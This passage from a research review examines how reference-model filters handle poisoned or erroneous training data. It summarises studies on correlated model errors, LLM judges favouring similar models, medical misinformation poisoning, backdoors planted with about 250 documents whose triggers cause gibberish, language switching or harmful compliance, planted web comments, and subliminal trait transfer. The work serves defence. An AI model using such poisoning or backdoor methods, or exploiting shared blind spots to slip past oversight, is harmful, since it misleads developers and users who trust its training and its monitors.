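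| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Same wrong answer if both guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (Hugging Face) | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Choosing a reference model from another developer helps only a little. After controlling for accuracy, two models from the same developer shared their errors 2.2 percentage points more often than models from different developers on HELM, and 6.6 points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Accuracy had a larger effect than developer on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average shared about 13.5 points more of their errors.

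These figures probably overstate how far models share misconceptions. The comparison with random guessing assumes that every wrong option is equally tempting, which is rarely true. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error, and this would affect accurate models most because they make fewer real errors. For filtering, though, tempting errors are the ones that matter, since a mistake that reads well is one many people and models find plausible.

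Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy and takes the models' probabilities into account. Let $c_{obs}$ be the chance that two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities. Let $c_{exp}$ be the same chance for two independent models that give the right answer the same average probability. The similarity is then

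$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}$$

Two models that each answer 70 per cent of four-option questions correctly would agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 52 per cent of the time if their answers were independent. If they actually agree 76 per cent of the time, their similarity is 0.5.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. A developer who picks the most capable reference available may therefore get one whose errors overlap more with those of other capable models, including the student.

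Similarity also affects how models judge each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67 per cent of those from a large Llama model, although the Llama model scored 10 points higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one.

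As a rough illustration, suppose a language model wrote some of the training text and made 100 mistakes in it. The reference model gets 60 of those cases right and the other 40 wrong. If it chose at random among three wrong answers, it would give the same wrong answer as the writer in about 13 of the 40 cases. At the average rate on HELM, it would do so in 24.

The effect of such agreement on excess loss would depend on which model shares the reference's mistake. If the student shares it, both models might give the wrong answer a probability of 60 per cent and the right one 10 per cent. Both answers have an excess loss of zero, so the scores do nothing to correct the student. If only the model that wrote the text shares the mistake, the filter does harm by selecting the error for training. A wrong answer with a probability of 60 per cent under the reference and 10 per cent under the student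 has an excess loss of 1.8, high enough to be selected. In the mathematics experiments of Lin and colleagues, the reference and student started from the same base model, and GPT models had written part of the reference's training text, so both kinds of overlap are plausible there. This is an inference, because Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues measured answers and verdicts, not losses on training text.

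A student with independent knowledge can still avoid repeating its supervisor's mistakes. Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiments with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. On test questions that the supervisor got wrong but the larger model could answer after fine-tuning on correct labels, a student trained only on the supervisor's labels answered 72 per cent correctly. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes were less like the supervisor's, though the correlation between similarity and gain fell from −0.85 to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. If the errors of capable models keep converging, students will have less independent knowledge to correct their references' mistakes.

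### Medical falsehoods that benchmarks missed

Unlike an honest error, planted text is about a subject the attacker chose. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on the Pile by replacing a small share of the training tokens with medical misinformation. They trained models of 1.3 and 4 billion parameters on the altered data, and human reviewers judged whether the models' text about medical topics was harmful.

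The lowest dose that significantly increased harm was 0.001 per cent of the training tokens, in the larger model. According to figures quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, that dose was one million tokens out of 100 billion, from 2,000 articles about vaccines, and it increased harmful content by 4.8 per cent.

The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the standard benchmarks, which included medical exam questions, as one would expect if few questions touched on the poisoned subjects. This is direct evidence for treating the two ceilings separately, since a developer who looked only at test scores couldn't have told a model that had learned the falsehoods from one that hadn't.

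Alber and colleagues didn't test a reference-model filter, so we can only infer how one would have scored these articles. The articles were fluent, so a reference model with little medical knowledge would probably score them much like sound articles. A reference model that had learned the relevant medicine might give a false claim a lower probability than the true one, but its loss on a whole article would also depend on thousands of ordinary words.

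A reference model would be less likely to have learned a planted claim if it were trained only on moderated sources. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* divides the Pile into sources with expert or organised moderation, such as the PubMed archives, and sources open to unverified contributions, such as Common Crawl. Most mentions of the medical concepts came from PubMed, but Common Crawl contributed a significant share.

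This kind of harm doesn't require an attacker. TechSpot reports that the researchers also acknowledge "incidental" poisoning by misinformation already widespread online. A reference model trained on the same web pages would probably have learned that misinformation too, as it would any misconception that many websites repeat.

### The number of planted documents

Alber and colleagues described the amount of planted text as a share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the absolute number of planted documents matters more. They studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. In their main experiments, the trigger made the model produce gibberish.

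The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the others, all at the two smallest sizes, got half or double that amount. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 planted documents, although the largest models had been trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It didn't work with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

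Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They also found it when they fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In the fine-tuning experiments, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

These experiments used no filter, but their result affects how strict a filter must be. A filter that removes 90 per cent of planted documents would reduce 1,000 of them to 100, which was too few to work in the experiments. If the corpus and the number of planted documents both grow tenfold, the same filter lets 1,000 through. A filter strict enough for a small corpus may therefore be too weak for a large one, even if its error rate stays the same.

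A filter that used the reference's loss alone would probably catch the gibberish, because random tokens have a high loss under any model that hasn't learned them. Their excess loss would be near zero at first, like that of the unfamiliar planted phrase in the earlier example. The backdoor that switches language is harder to catch, because both halves of such a document could be ordinary prose. The threshold of 250 documents may not apply to other behaviours, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex ones need more.

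### Planted comments in a working pipeline

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested planted text against the published filtering pipeline for Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3. The pipeline applies rules, a language detector and a learned quality classifier. To avoid harming real websites, they replaced readers' comments with planted ones in stored copies of web pages.

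About 3.4 per cent of the sampled pages had comment sections, and the text-extraction software kept 72 per cent of the comments. The filters then kept 5.5 per cent of the pages with planted comments, compared with 7.2 per cent of the same kind of page with its original comments. A planted comment would therefore reach the training data from about 0.13 per cent of all pages, which is about twice the share of documents that Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3.

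The filters removed most of the planted comments, but they also removed most of the ordinary ones. They kept ordinary comments only 1.3 times as often as planted ones, and Graf and colleagues found that the planted comments had no significant effect on filtering. This is probably because the classifier scores the whole page, and the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words.

The quality classifier in this pipeline doesn't use a reference model's loss on each token. A filter that did would at least score the comment separately from the page around it. But some of the planted text in the study's training experiments made claims such as that pilots prefer Boeing planes to Airbus ones. A reference model that gave the two names similar probabilities would have a similar loss on either claim, so its loss would not show which one someone had planted.

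Graf and colleagues also tested rewriting documents with a language model before training, as some developers now do to get cleaner text. Rewriting removed cruder planted text, such as the gibberish used for backdoors, but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. This is unsurprising, since a good paraphrase keeps the original's meaning.

Filters did even worse in a small test on fine-tuning data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 planted examples with 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset. The researchers tried three anomaly detectors, which look for text unlike the rest of the data, and a language model that judged each example's quality. They set the anomaly cut-off to flag 2 per cent of the data. Most configurations caught none of the planted examples, although flagging 2 per cent at random would catch two on average. The planted examples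 looked like ordinary mathematics questions and answers, so they were neither unusual nor of poor quality.

The language-model judge is the most similar of these to a reference model, but it gave explicit verdicts. Neither study measured excess loss, so they support only the broader point that a filter designed to catch bad writing or unusual text can miss text that is neither.

### Traits with no visible sign

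Even careful reading of every example may not reveal what a model will learn from it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pass on a preference through text unrelated to that preference, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) follows their procedure, which begins with an ordinary chat model. A prompt such as "You love cats" turns one copy into the teacher, which then answers unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The researchers remove any answers that visibly refer to the trait and fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. When asked questions such as what its favourite animal is, the student names the teacher's favourite more often.

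According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), Cloud and colleagues' filter checked the format of the answers and removed 23 to 38 per cent of the number data. They also found the effect when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that they found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

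None of this filtering used a reference model's losses, but a calculation with made-up numbers suggests why such a filter would work poorly. Suppose the teacher's love of cats makes the loss on its answers 0.1 nats lower, on average, under the teacher than under the original model. The loss can easily vary by several nats from one number sequence to the next, so a filter that scores answers one at a time can't detect the difference. Over 10,000 answers, the differences add up to 1,000 nats, which is plenty for the student to learn from.

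Cloud and colleagues' theory suggested that the student and teacher had to start from the same parameters. They proved that, under certain conditions, learning from the teacher's output moves such a student towards the teacher, and they found no transfer between models that started independently. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that the preference changes the numbers in a way that depends on the model's internal structure, and that only a model with a similar structure can turn that change back into the same preference.

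Using an unrelated teacher probably lowers the risk of subliminal learning without removing it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting parameters, the pretraining text and its order, the model size and the architecture, and found that the teacher and student didn't need to share any of them. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as most consistent when the two derive from the same model.

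Researchers also disagree about how much the effect depends on the fine-tuning method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by training only a small set of parameters added to the model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that the effect doesn't require LoRA.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's, so testing only for the teacher's trait can make the data look safer than it is. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* used each student as the teacher of the next and found that, where the trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly over later generations.

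Changing the text can remove the signal even when a reader can't detect it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites earlier results in which shuffling the numbers in the answers, or paraphrasing the answers, destroyed the effect. Rewriting therefore works well against traits that depend on details a paraphrase changes, but poorly against false claims, which a paraphrase is supposed to preserve.

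In most reference-model filtering, people wrote the text, so its wording carries no traces of a teacher. But a reference with a hidden preference might still pass it on through the text it selects. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a variant called Logit-Linear Selection, in which a model prompted to have a trait scores existing examples instead of writing new ones, and the student trains on those that agree with it. The examples are preference data (pairs of replies with one marked as better), and the scoring model was given its trait on purpose, so extending the result to pretraining filters is still an inference. That inference is consistent with the work of Udandarao and colleagues, who showed that selection by a reference is itself a form of distillation.

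### Clean training and outside checks

Filtering is only one defence against planted text. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups defences by whether they act before, during or after training. Several of those that act after training rely on a small set of clean data.

Further training on clean text is the simplest of these, and it often weakens the effect. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the language-switching backdoor gradually became less reliable. How quickly it faded depended on how the planted text had been mixed into the data, for reasons they could not explain. They did not test whether backdoors survive the full sequence of training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

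Graf and colleagues tested part of that sequence. They trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, then fine-tuned them on clean chat and safety examples. They measured how often a model gave the statement favouring the attacker's choice a higher probability than the same statement with the names swapped. These are the increases over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points:

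| Parameters | Before fine-tuning, 0.001% planted | Before fine-tuning, 0.1% planted | After fine-tuning, 0.001% planted | After fine-tuning, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

At the higher dose, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect after fine-tuning and the largest about 14 per cent. Each score averages only three pairs of companies with 20 test items each, so differences of 2 or 3 points mean little. A smaller shift in probabilities doesn't prove that the model has forgotten the claims, because fine-tuning might only have changed how it answers in a chat.

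At the lower dose, the effect before fine-tuning grew with model size. But the larger models also trained on more text, so at the same percentage, the largest model trained on 20 times as many planted tokens as the smallest. The growth is therefore not clear evidence that larger models are easier to mislead, and it roughly fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the absolute amount of planted text matters.

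In their medical experiments, Alber and colleagues tried to reduce harmful output by adding a prompt that asked for evidence-based answers, supplying the model with relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuning on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these reduced it significantly. Their models had not been trained to follow instructions, which may explain why the prompt and the abstracts didn't help. The tests were also too limited to rule out a modest benefit.

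Checking the model's output against an outside source worked better. In Alber and colleagues' method, GPT-4 breaks a passage into simple statements, such as that a certain drug may treat a certain disease. An algorithm then looks up each statement in a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 such relationships drawn from PubMed. If a statement has no match, the method flags the passage. It caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful passages.

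One advantage of this method over a reference model is that, once GPT-4 has extracted the statements, it doesn't rely on another language model to judge their plausibility. But in its present form it would filter training data poorly. The supplement gives a precision of 80.3 per cent and an accuracy of 78.1 per cent. Since the method caught 91.9 per cent of harmful passages, these figures imply that about 71 per cent of the test passages were harmful and that it also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. False passages are far rarer in training data, so nearly everything it removed there would be sound. It would also flag true findings that the database doesn't yet contain.

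Graf and colleagues propose using information about where text came from. A developer could remove readers' comments or filter them separately from the main page, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare copies of a page from different dates to find newly added text. They did not test these proposals. Comparing copies would flag true new comments as readily as planted ones, but it would narrow down the text that needs a slower check against outside sources.
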